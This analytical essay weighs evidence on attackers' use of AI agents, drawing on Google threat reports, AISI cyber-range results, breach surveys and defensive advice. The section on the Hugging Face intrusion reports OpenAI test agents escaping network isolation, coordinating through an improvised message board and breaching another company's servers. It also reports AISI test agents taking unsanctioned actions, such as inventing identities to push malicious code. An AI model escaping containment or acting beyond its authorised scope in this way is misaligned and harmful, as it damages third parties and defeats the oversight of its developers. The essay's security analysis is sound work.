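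A wider search also finds more dramatic cases, even if attackers' behavior stays the same. If, for example, one intrusion in 200 is dramatic, a team that examines 100 has a 39% chance of finding at least one such case, and a team that examines 400 has an 87% chance.

The publication dates make the latest change look faster than it was. Most of the cases in the September report dated from April to June, while the November report includes events from late October. The reports came out ten weeks apart, but the activity they describe can be four months or more apart. Google used to take longer to publish its findings. For example, GTIG found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025 and reported it in November. As the delay shortens, one report can show several months of change since the last.

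Google's wording has come to suggest greater autonomy. In February, Google defined agentic AI as systems that act "without constant human oversight". The September passage that Gizmodo quotes repeats part of that definition nearly word for word, but describes systems that make decisions "without the need for human oversight". Without the word "constant", the phrase describes a system that nobody has to check rather than one that someone checks occasionally. The change may be deliberate or just loose editing, but a reader comparing the two phrases would think that attackers had advanced further than the cases show.

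Google has also announced roughly the same transition several times. In September it wrote that threat actors had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions", and in November that they "increasingly move beyond basic prompting". Its publications disagree about when the change happened. Mandiant's summary places the move to "highly autonomous and adaptive attacks" in the months after early 2025, but the February 2026 tracker, which covers the last quarter of 2025, found only experiments and early interest in agents.

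Google's later reports omit some useful distinctions. In November 2025, Google listed five families of AI-enabled malware and marked each as either experimental or "observed in operations". A similar table in Google's May issue includes PROMPTFLUX but has no column for status. The surrounding text still calls such malware "often experimental", but readers who see only the table will miss that warning.

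Our best guess is that attackers' use of agents grew substantially between late 2025 and late 2026, and that Google's reports show the direction of that change more reliably than its dates or pace. The reports give good evidence that attackers have passed a previously stated limit only when a later case clearly contradicts the earlier statement. Hexstrike in May and exploit_agent in November meet that standard fairly well, but the announcements of new phases and eras do not.

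Counts of exploited flaws depend less on wording. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, GTIG concluded that AI is "measurably changing" the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. According to Google figures reported by Otto, attackers exploited an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025. In August 2026 they exploited 22, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier that year.

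Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for August's 22 zero-days. If zero-days arrived independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would come up less than once in 30 years. But they don't arrive independently. The attackers who exploited PaperCut used two flaws together, which may account for two of the 22. One month is also a short period, and defenders who use AI to search for intrusions may be catching more zero-days than before. The count supports the view that something changed in 2026, but it doesn't show how many of the 22 involved AI. The tool exploit_agent would not have added to the count, because it works only on flaws with patches.

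## Controlled tests: what AI agents achieve on practice networks

Google's reports can't show how often attacks by AI agents succeed, because failed attacks often go unrecorded. Tests are better for this because researchers can run agents on the same network many times, record every step and know how much help the agents had. In tests during 2026, the best agents did well, at least on networks where nobody was trying to stop them. If agents had done badly, there would be good reason to doubt Google's cases.

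### Two simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the network without human help in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative, and suggests that Mythos Preview usually got far into the network.

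These results also depend on how much computing power the agents get. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that each doubling of the computing budget let agents complete roughly the same number of additional steps, with no sign of the gains levelling off. An attacker running agents on someone else's AI account might therefore get further than one who has to pay for the computing power.

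On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows systems for its corporate, management and research work. The agents started with a network connection but no login. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

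OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. It succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Luck is unlikely to explain 12 successes out of 12. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would happen less than one time in 20. But some headlines made the model look faster than it typically was. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, used the time of the fastest run, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives as 5 hours 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50. The median run took nearly three times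 as long.

How the agents got in may matter more than how long they took, because they did much more than follow set steps. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

### Agents against professionals on a live network

AISI's 20 hours is an estimate of how long a person would need, but *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI agents on the same task. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. Each person worked for up to ten hours. The AI agents included ARTEMIS, a multi-agent framework the researchers had built, which they ran once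 with each of two sets of models. The agents worked on their own, though a researcher watched them and could stop them.

The researchers scored each weakness for technical difficulty and for the harm it could cause. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one professional and ahead of nine. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. It would have come third on the number of valid findings alone, because two people had 13 each.

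According to the study's abstract, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and only 55% of its findings were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

The agents often made mistakes that a person would not. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the website had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical screens, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found in a remote-control tool. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers would not load its page.

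Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed. It found each of them at least once, so the main difficulty was probably knowing where to look rather than carrying out the attack. Attackers can supply that knowledge themselves, and the instruction files in the six-hour campaign may have done so. If they did, an agent with good instructions would be more dangerous than it appears in tests without hints.

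The study used models from 2025, so its rankings are out of date, but its human baseline is still useful because few other tests have one.

### The ten-hour attack was real

An AI-agent attack that eSecurity Planet advertised as "simulated" in September 2026 was real. The advertisement, at the end of its article on Google's report, was for a story about how the attack breached an enterprise network in ten hours. That story, *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026), describes a real attacker, as does the original account, Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. Unit 42's investigators had responded to the intrusion as part of a ransomware case.

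The attacker got in through an exposed programming interface. Agents then mapped the network, searched the company's code for passwords and took over the system that stored its most important credentials. They also gained access to the company's own AI services, which the attacker used to support further moves. The company's rules against unreviewed code changes stopped an attempt to plant backdoors. Finally, the agents wrote the attacker an 80-page report on the company's security.

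Unit 42, which investigated the attack and sells defences against such attacks, estimates that this would normally have taken human operators about two weeks. During ransom negotiations, the attacker told the investigators that the agents used leading AI models. This may have been a boast, but the files left behind also suggested that AI was used. A person set the objectives and made the important decisions.

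The case is therefore fairly good real-world evidence for Google's claim. It describes an attack on a single organisation's internal systems, which is harder than the bulk credential theft of the six-hour campaign.

### What the tests leave out

Real networks have people defending them. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team or anyone else to respond to alerts. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. At the university, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked.

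This omission probably matters most for espionage. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic study from June, did include defences on the machines. Agents could alter their attacks to get past them, but they left warning signals, and their results varied greatly from run to run. The study describes the agents as "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The Astra models have since done much better on Zero Energy, but that test had no defenders, so their success does not show that they can stay hidden.

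AISI also accidentally gave the agents on Zero Energy an advantage. A misconfigured router let them pretend to be inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

Other differences make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old servers. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on and which several of Google's cases involved. A criminal can choose the weakest of thousands of targets, while an agent in a test has to attack the one it is given. AISI also tested the models alone, although it noted that a person steering them could improve the results.

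### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but they reached it anyway and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers.

OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on an internal service meant for downloading software. By late June, agents had found a new flaw in that service and taken control of it. An alert on 27 June led staff to a test run, but they decided not to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, fixed what it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

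They then found passwords and tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these, along with flaws they had discovered in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of its servers, download four private code repositories and obtain some internal data. They went from one server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

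Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored on those systems. Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

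The likely cause was that agents kept working on tasks they couldn't solve. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were about 22% of the 898 total, but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they were allowed to work.

A similar incident at AISI suggests that this was not unique to OpenAI. In AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. These agents did not have to escape, because AISI had given them internet access. AISI later restricted that access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The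 restriction makes tests safer but perhaps less like real attacks.

The Hugging Face case covers some conditions that the tests left out. The network was real, its owner had not agreed to the attack, and no person directed the agents. The agents also found and exploited zero-days, which Google had not seen attackers' own systems do without human help. They were noisy, but this made little difference at OpenAI, where staff saw the early alerts and let the tests continue. If real defenders don't act on alerts, a practice network without defenders may be more realistic than it seems.

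The case adds much less to the evidence about criminals and spies. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, concludes from this and similar incidents that an end-to-end intrusion at machine speed no longer requires a skilled attacker. These agents didn't need one, but an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a more restricted form, did less. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. In July, an ordinary criminal had no access to the research model, the less restricted form of Sol or the extra reasoning time.

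OpenAI predicts that attackers will adopt groups of agents like these and calls this a credible near-term threat. The prediction is reasonable. OpenAI also reports that the agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about accidental break-ins, but less so about criminals, who would ask the agents to break in.

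### Why attackers do less than the models can

Attackers in the published cases have not used everything the best models can do. The ten-hour attack needed no new flaw, and exploit_agent works from patches that developers have already published. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model found several zero-days in real products, including a widely deployed database system.

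Part of this gap comes from timing. Most of the cases in Google's September report happened between April and June, when the best result on The Last Ones was three successes in ten attempts. That April result is a fairer comparison than the Zero Energy result, which came months later and is weak evidence of what attackers could do that spring. The April result also makes the six-hour campaign easy to believe, because managing scans and fixing broken scripts is much easier than taking over a company network.

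Attackers also have trouble getting help from the best models. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, but risks losing the account. But refusals are not a reliable barrier. Claude Code refused the university task, while ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying model, met no refusals.

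Open-weight models avoid the problem but are less capable. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. The attackers Hunt.io investigated nevertheless used DeepSeek V4-Pro against governments in Asia. Price may help explain their choice, since a full-length run on the range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek and $85 with Claude Opus.

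Results also depend on the user's skill in setting up agents. At the university, GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but came last in a simpler framework. Many criminals probably get results closer to those from the simpler framework. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that the skill needed is falling, because coding agents can write and run attack scripts on demand and chatbots can help people install them.

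But many attackers may not need more capable agents. A thief who can log in with a stolen password gains little from an agent that can invent new attacks on a hardened network. This seems the most likely explanation for ordinary crime, and it would leave the gap in place even if better models became freely available. It is less convincing for spies, who can't always choose an easier target and so have the most to gain from agents like those on Zero Energy.

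## Statements and counts: whether all attackers now use AI

When Google published its September report, John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told journalists that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that "their operations have benefited". ITPro and The Hacker News both carried the statement, which is much broader than the cases in the report could establish. Most attackers could find some use for a chatbot, though few need an agent that can take over a hardened network.

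### An assumption about any use at all

Hultquist was making an assumption. He didn't claim that GTIG had caught every group using AI, and GTIG couldn't have, since it sees only some of what attackers do.

The phrase "in some capacity" also covers very minor use, so a group counts if one member asks a chatbot to correct an email. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarises the American telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, reports that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. If hackers used AI at the same rate as these employees, and each decided independently, a group of five would have a 95% chance of including at least one user. The assumption is therefore plausible for most groups, although a few lone or very secretive hackers may avoid AI.

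It is unclear from Hultquist's sentence whether he was assuming that attackers had benefited from AI or reporting something GTIG had observed. Using AI doesn't guarantee a benefit. The China-linked group, for example, failed to build its testing agent.

None of this means that all attackers use AI agents. Hultquist's description covers a criminal who uses a model to translate a ransom note as well as a group whose agents scan the internet. He spoke of agents in the future tense, saying that AI "will be especially challenging as it is applied agentically".

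### How the headlines moved to agents

ITPro kept "assume" and "in some capacity" in its headline but added that hackers were ramping up automated attacks. The Hacker News ran the statement under a headline about autonomous agents stealing credentials. SecurityWeek reported that AI was giving "lesser-resourced attackers" the reach of a nation state, extending Google's remark about the six-hour campaign to a whole class of attackers. Someone who skimmed these headlines could easily conclude that every attacker uses agents, though that claim appears in none of them.

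The strongest wording came from Google, not journalists. Kidwai (2026) took the phrase "era of autonomous attacks" in the headline of *Google Issues Ominous Warning* from Google's November slogan.

### Breach investigations

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant's annual review, gives examples of attacks that involve AI but doesn't count them, though Mandiant is well placed to do so. The review draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and gives the frequency of common attack techniques to a tenth of a percentage point. For example, intruders used command-line and scripting tools in 45.9% of cases. Some of the AI examples, such as fake AI products used as bait and attacks on AI companies, don't require the attacker to use AI. The clearest case of AI use is QUIETVAULT, which used victims' own AI tools.

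In *M-Trends 2026*, a post introducing the review, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Jurgen Kutscher runs Mandiant's consulting business and works for the same company as Hultquist. Their statements are compatible because Hultquist was speaking more than eight months after the end of 2025, and about any use of AI at all. If a chatbot improves a phishing email and an employee falls for it, the attacker has used AI, but an investigator would still attribute the breach to phishing.

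Verizon's sample is broader, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Its almost one hundred contributors include police forces, cyber insurance brokers and reinsurers, which makes it the nearest thing to a count based on law enforcement and insurance records. Verizon classifies breaches by how the attacker got in, which was through a software flaw in 31% of cases, phishing in 16% and stolen credentials in 13%. It doesn't give the share that involved AI.

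Verizon's 31% figure includes every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not AI was involved, but several outlets reported it as a finding about AI. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* claims in its headline that AI helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) makes the same mistake, and CGTN (2026) writes that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials. The confusion probably arose because Verizon also warned that AI was helping attackers exploit known flaws faster.

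### Surveys, complaints and growth rates

Surveys of victims do estimate the share of attacks that involve AI, and some of the estimates are very high. IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", a 56% increase, which implies about 16% the year before. Most of these breaches involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. Victims may well recognise a deepfake, at least afterwards, but few could tell whether AI helped write a piece of malware. IBM's announcement doesn't explain how the organisations decided whether a breach was AI-enabled.

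In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) quotes the survey's finding that AI involvement was "the norm, not the exception". Respondents may have inferred that attackers used AI from how convincing the messages were, but criminals could write convincing messages before chatbots existed. Security teams may also find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to blame an employee who clicked on a link.

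CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) applies the figure to attacks in its headline but to surveyed victims in its first sentence. The two percentages could be very different. If 100 victims each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them encountered AI in only one attack each, AI would have featured in 28% of attacks. The underlying study appears to be Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, a security company's annual survey of IT and security professionals.

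CrowdStrike, another security company, found that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*. This growth rate doesn't show what share of all attacks came from them, since an 89% increase could be a rise from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. Those losses equal about 5% of the $16.6 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. But many of these frauds involve no break-in, and a complaint presumably counted only if the victim suspected AI.

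| Source | Sample | Who identified the AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Its investigations in 2025 | Investigators | Examples, no share |
| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches, October 2024 to November 2025 | Nobody, for individual breaches | No share |
| IBM | 602 breached organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Unclear | 25% of malicious breaches |
| Proofpoint | Ransomware victims in a global survey | Victims | 65% said AI made the attack more effective |
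| CBS News | Ransomware victims in a global survey | Victims | 84% of victims |
| ASIS International | Attacks CrowdStrike tracked in 2025 | CrowdStrike's analysts | 89% increase, no share |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Presumably victims | Over 22,000 complaints |

### Why AI use leaves few traces

Attackers use AI mostly before they touch the victim's systems. If a model writes a script, it may look to an investigator much like one that a person wrote or copied. Using a model to summarise a target's annual report or explain an error message leaves no trace in the victim's records. Verizon asks whether attackers' use of AI would even be "notable or visible" to the organisation they attack.

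Agents are sometimes easier to recognise, but investigators still need logs from the time of the intrusion. Kutscher describes malware that stayed on victims' network equipment for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. In such a case, investigators may not be able to tell how the intruder got in, let alone whether a chatbot helped.

Breach records therefore probably omit most AI use, while surveys may include many cases where victims only imagined it. The true share of breaches in which AI gave the attacker some help could be well above IBM's 25%, but no published count can confirm this.

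### What known AI users do with it

Anthropic's records have the opposite problem, because everyone in them used AI. They can't show what share of attackers use it, but they show what those users wanted. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. About 80% had misused Claude Code, and 67% had sought help developing malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network.

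This is probably the best evidence against reading Hultquist's statement as one about agents. Even among attackers who had access to an agent, few were recorded using it for that part of an intrusion. But the data end in March 2026, and the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher was rising, from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

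Verizon's full *2026 DBIR* analyses 793 users banned by Anthropic and finds that they mostly wanted help with familiar methods. The median technique was already available in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted ways of getting in, yet its share of breaches in Verizon's own data had barely changed in several years.

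Criminals' discussions cast more doubt on how much AI helps them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined 97,895 threads from underground forums that mentioned AI or related terms, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. Skilled hackers used AI to check errors and write routine code. Beginners got little from it, because ready-made attack scripts already did what they needed. AI had the clearest effects on businesses that criminals had already automated, such as search engine fraud and social media bots.

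Sundriyal and colleagues found a similar unevenness on Dread, a dark web forum, where they collected about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments. Communities that share tools and techniques often discussed AI, but those concerned with document forgery, bank fraud and money laundering rarely did. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to how much criminals use AI, since a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it.

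Hughes and colleagues' findings cast doubt on SecurityWeek's headline about lesser-resourced attackers. But their main sample ended in December 2025, before most of the agent cases that Google and others have described, and the researchers deliberately left out state hackers and organised crime groups. The findings are good evidence that many ordinary criminals had gained little from AI by then, but weak evidence about other attackers.

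### The dispute over exaggeration

Sceptics argue that old weaknesses still explain most breaches. Kutscher attributes the "vast majority" of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. In 661 cases cited in Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 67% of root causes involved logins and identities, and a second login check was missing where it mattered 59% of the time. Juan Carlos Munera, a security practitioner, argues in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that AI is a catalyst and that the attacking groups and their techniques are largely unchanged.

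These points are persuasive about the causes of breaches, but they don't show that attackers aren't using AI. An agent can exploit a missing login check as easily as a person can. It is quite possible that old weaknesses explain nearly every breach and that AI helped the attacker in most of them.

Another objection is that companies profit from alarm. Hughes and colleagues use the term "criti-hype" for warnings that make a technology seem more powerful and so help to attract investment. They apply it to the AI industry's talk of existential risk, but it could also apply to security companies. IBM, for example, sells security software, and it published its one-in-four figure alongside a finding that companies using AI in their defences saved nearly $2 million per breach. Anthropic's November 2025 report was criticised for giving outsiders too little to check, and the same criticism applies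 to several of these surveys.

The main reply is that speed and scale matter even when the methods are old. If an attack works on one target in 1,000, an attacker who can try 100,000 targets instead of 10,000 gets 100 victims instead of 10, with no new technique. Verizon's finding on phishing doesn't rule this out, because phishing's share of breaches can stay the same while the number of breaches rises. Munera accepts that greater speed and reach are a significant problem.

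Writing exploits faster helps attackers because defenders are slow to fix flaws. In Verizon's data, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix critical flaws, up from 32 a year earlier. If AI cut the time attackers need to write an exploit from two weeks to one day, they would gain 13 days in which many targets were still vulnerable. The gain would be smaller for flaws that attackers find first, and Kutscher estimates that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available.

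Attacks can also get faster for reasons other than AI. Criminals who break in often hand over their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools during the break-in, which requires the groups to cooperate but doesn't require AI.

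Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI models, cloud services and security products. But it sees evidence that few others can, so outsiders can't simply dismiss what it reports, even though they often can't check it.

We give more weight to Kutscher's statement than to Hultquist's, because a company that sells security has little to gain from playing down AI's part in breaches. Hultquist's assumption is probably close to the truth, but it is so broad that almost no evidence could count against it. Mandiant could help settle the question by adding AI to the techniques it counts each year, though that count would only be a minimum.

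## What defenders were told to do, and what they did

Most of the advice that followed Google's September report was older than AI agents. CyberInsider recommends that organisations restrict cloud credentials tightly, replace exposed ones, watch for unusual use of computing power and APIs, and protect the files that configure AI agents. The six-hour credential theft is a useful test of this advice because its main stages are public. But outsiders don't know how the attacker got into the cloud account, so they can only judge each measure against the likely methods.

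### Measures against the six-hour attack

| Measure | Break-in | Scans by the agents | Later use of the stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Stops it if the attacker phished a password | No effect | Stops logins that use only a password |
| Narrow permissions | No effect | Stop them if the account can't start machines or run new software | Limit the damage |
| Short-lived credentials | Stop it if the stolen key has expired | Slow them at most | Stop it after expiry |
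| Limits on outgoing traffic | No effect | Stop or slow them | No effect |
| Alerts on computing use and quota requests | No effect | Reveal them | May reveal it in the next victim's account |
| Review of agent instruction files | No effect | May reveal them | No effect |

Phishing-resistant login relies on a passkey or a physical security key that works only on the genuine website, so a fake site can't collect anything useful. It doesn't protect API keys, which programs use without logging in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the executive edition of its annual review, also describes attackers getting round logins with stolen session tokens, which often stay valid after the user logs out. Other attackers phone the help desk and ask for a reset. Voice phishing accounted for 11% of the entry methods Mandiant identified in 2025, and email phishing for 6%.

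Narrow permissions would probably have helped most, because they work no matter how the attacker got in. A key that can only read one storage folder can't start new machines, whoever holds it. Similarly, an intruder who takes over a server through a software flaw gets only that server's permissions. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026), a reaction to the September report, addressed managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computer systems. Permissions matter even more to them, because one technician's account may reach dozens of customers.

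Making keys expire quickly is less useful on its own. If a key lasts an hour but can create other keys, the attacker only has to make a new one before the hour is up. Quick expiry would have done more to protect the outsiders whose credentials the agents collected, because a stolen key that expires within an hour no longer works when the thief offers it for sale the next day.

Limits on outgoing traffic could have stopped the scans even after the break-in. Many business servers need to contact only a few outside addresses, so an administrator can block the rest. Capping the rate of new addresses is weaker, since at one per second a single machine can still contact 21,600 in six hours. An attacker with full control of the account could remove either limit, unless changing it requires a separate login. The owner also has less reason to set these limits than to protect its own data, because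 the limits mainly protect other people.

Alerts only reveal an attack, and in this case someone would have had to act on them within hours. Ticong advises research institutions to trace sudden use of graphics chips, new servers and unexpected costs to an approved project and a known person. A bill may arrive too late to help, but the start of a new machine appears in the logs almost immediately. The owner could also automatically suspend new machines until someone approves them. This would interrupt legitimate work, so it suits accounts that rarely start machines. An alert on quota requests would have been more useful in the April theft of computing power than in the six-hour attack, since nothing published suggests that the six-hour attacker asked for a higher quota.

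Reviewing agent instruction files would probably not have prevented the attack, because the attacker supplied the files. In an organisation that didn't use agents, the files would have stood out to anyone who looked. Such reviews are more useful against TeamPCP, which plants files for the victim's own coding assistant, but they aren't enough. ITPro reports that the group also altered the descriptions of open-source packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones.

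Ticong advises ending active sessions and replacing exposed credentials before removing the attacker's machines. An attacker who is still logged in can start new machines, and an agent might do so within minutes.

Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant wrote their October guidance on ARTEX and similar frameworks to help organisations deal with what they call "machine-speed intrusions". In *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*, Geller (2026) described Google in November as the latest "high-profile authority" to warn organisations about these tools.

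Google Cloud's standing advice to customers, in *Vulnerability management with AI*, is to scan for flaws that outsiders can see, decide which systems matter most, fix the critical flaws and prepare response plans. Plans are especially valuable in a short attack, because a team that first has to find out who may switch off a production server could easily lose one of the six hours.

### Six hours compared with normal detection times

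Mandiant measures detection by dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone notices. The median was 14 days in 2025, which is 56 times as long as a six-hour campaign. It was up from 11 days in 2024 but still far below the 146 days SecurityWeek gives for 2015. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The median in both kinds of case was 122 days.

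The 14-day figure is a poor guide to how quickly a defender would notice a noisy attack by agents, because it mixes such attacks with very quiet ones. A short dwell time also doesn't always mean that the defenders were quick. In ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time. Organisations detected 52% of all intrusions themselves, up from 43% the year before, which is better evidence of progress.

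Dwell time also ends at detection, so it doesn't include the time needed to shut the intruder out. The figures are for 2025, before most of the known attacks by agents.

### How long it takes to fix a flaw

Comparing attackers' speed with the speed of patching is harder because the published figures measure different things. One common measure is the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives GTIG's figures as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. A negative figure means attackers were, on average, exploiting flaws before the patch was released.

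Google Cloud's *AI Threat Defense*, a marketing booklet for its security product, gives a different average of 1.6 days, citing a website called Zero Day Clock. The two figures probably cover different sets of flaws, so the difference doesn't show that attackers became slower.

Patching is still useful when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative, because a few flaws exploited months before a patch can pull the average below zero even if most attacks came afterwards. The Record reports that GTIG attributed the rise in exploitation in 2026 to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, rather than to a large number of new zero-days. Faster patching would help against many of those attacks.

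Researchers and companies disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, so defenders have more to patch. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed from January through August, well under 1%. Choosing the right flaws to fix first may therefore matter more than fixing all of them faster.

Developers also have to write the patch. Google reported in November 2026 that developers took an average of about 59 days to fix a flaw a decade ago and more than 170 days in 2025. These numbers probably come from Veracode, a company that scans software for flaws. Veracode's *State of Software Security, Vol. 10*, published in 2019, gives an average of 171 days, up from 59 in the first edition in 2010. If that is the source, Google's dates are several years too late. Its figure for 2025 is also too low, since Veracode's *State of Software Security 2025* gives an average of 252 days.

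Veracode's averages measure how long developers take to remove flaws that scans find in applications, not how quickly customers install a finished update. Verizon's median of 43 days for organisations to fully fix critical flaws comes closer to measuring installation time.

The typical flaw in Veracode's data took as long to fix in 2019 as in 2010, with a median of 59 days in both years. Cyentia's *State of Software Security, Vol. 10*, a summary by Veracode's research partner, explains that a growing number of unresolved flaws pushed up the average. If five flaws take 20, 40, 59, 80 and 96 days to fix, for example, the average and the median are both 59 days. If the slowest takes 656 days instead, the average rises to 171 days and the median doesn't change. The main problem in those years was therefore old flaws that developers left alone, rather than slower work in general.

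More recent data also show a large backlog. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that between 86% and 97% of the open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. These percentages may overstate how slowly firms fix flaws, because they exclude flaws that have already been fixed. If a firm fixed 95 of every 100 flaws within a week and ignored the rest, almost all its open flaws would soon be old. Attackers can still use those old flaws, and an agent that scans thousands of machines is well suited to finding them.

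| What is timed | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off from one criminal group to another | 22 seconds (median, 2025) | Mandiant |
| The credential theft campaign, without the break-in | Under 6 hours | CyberInsider |
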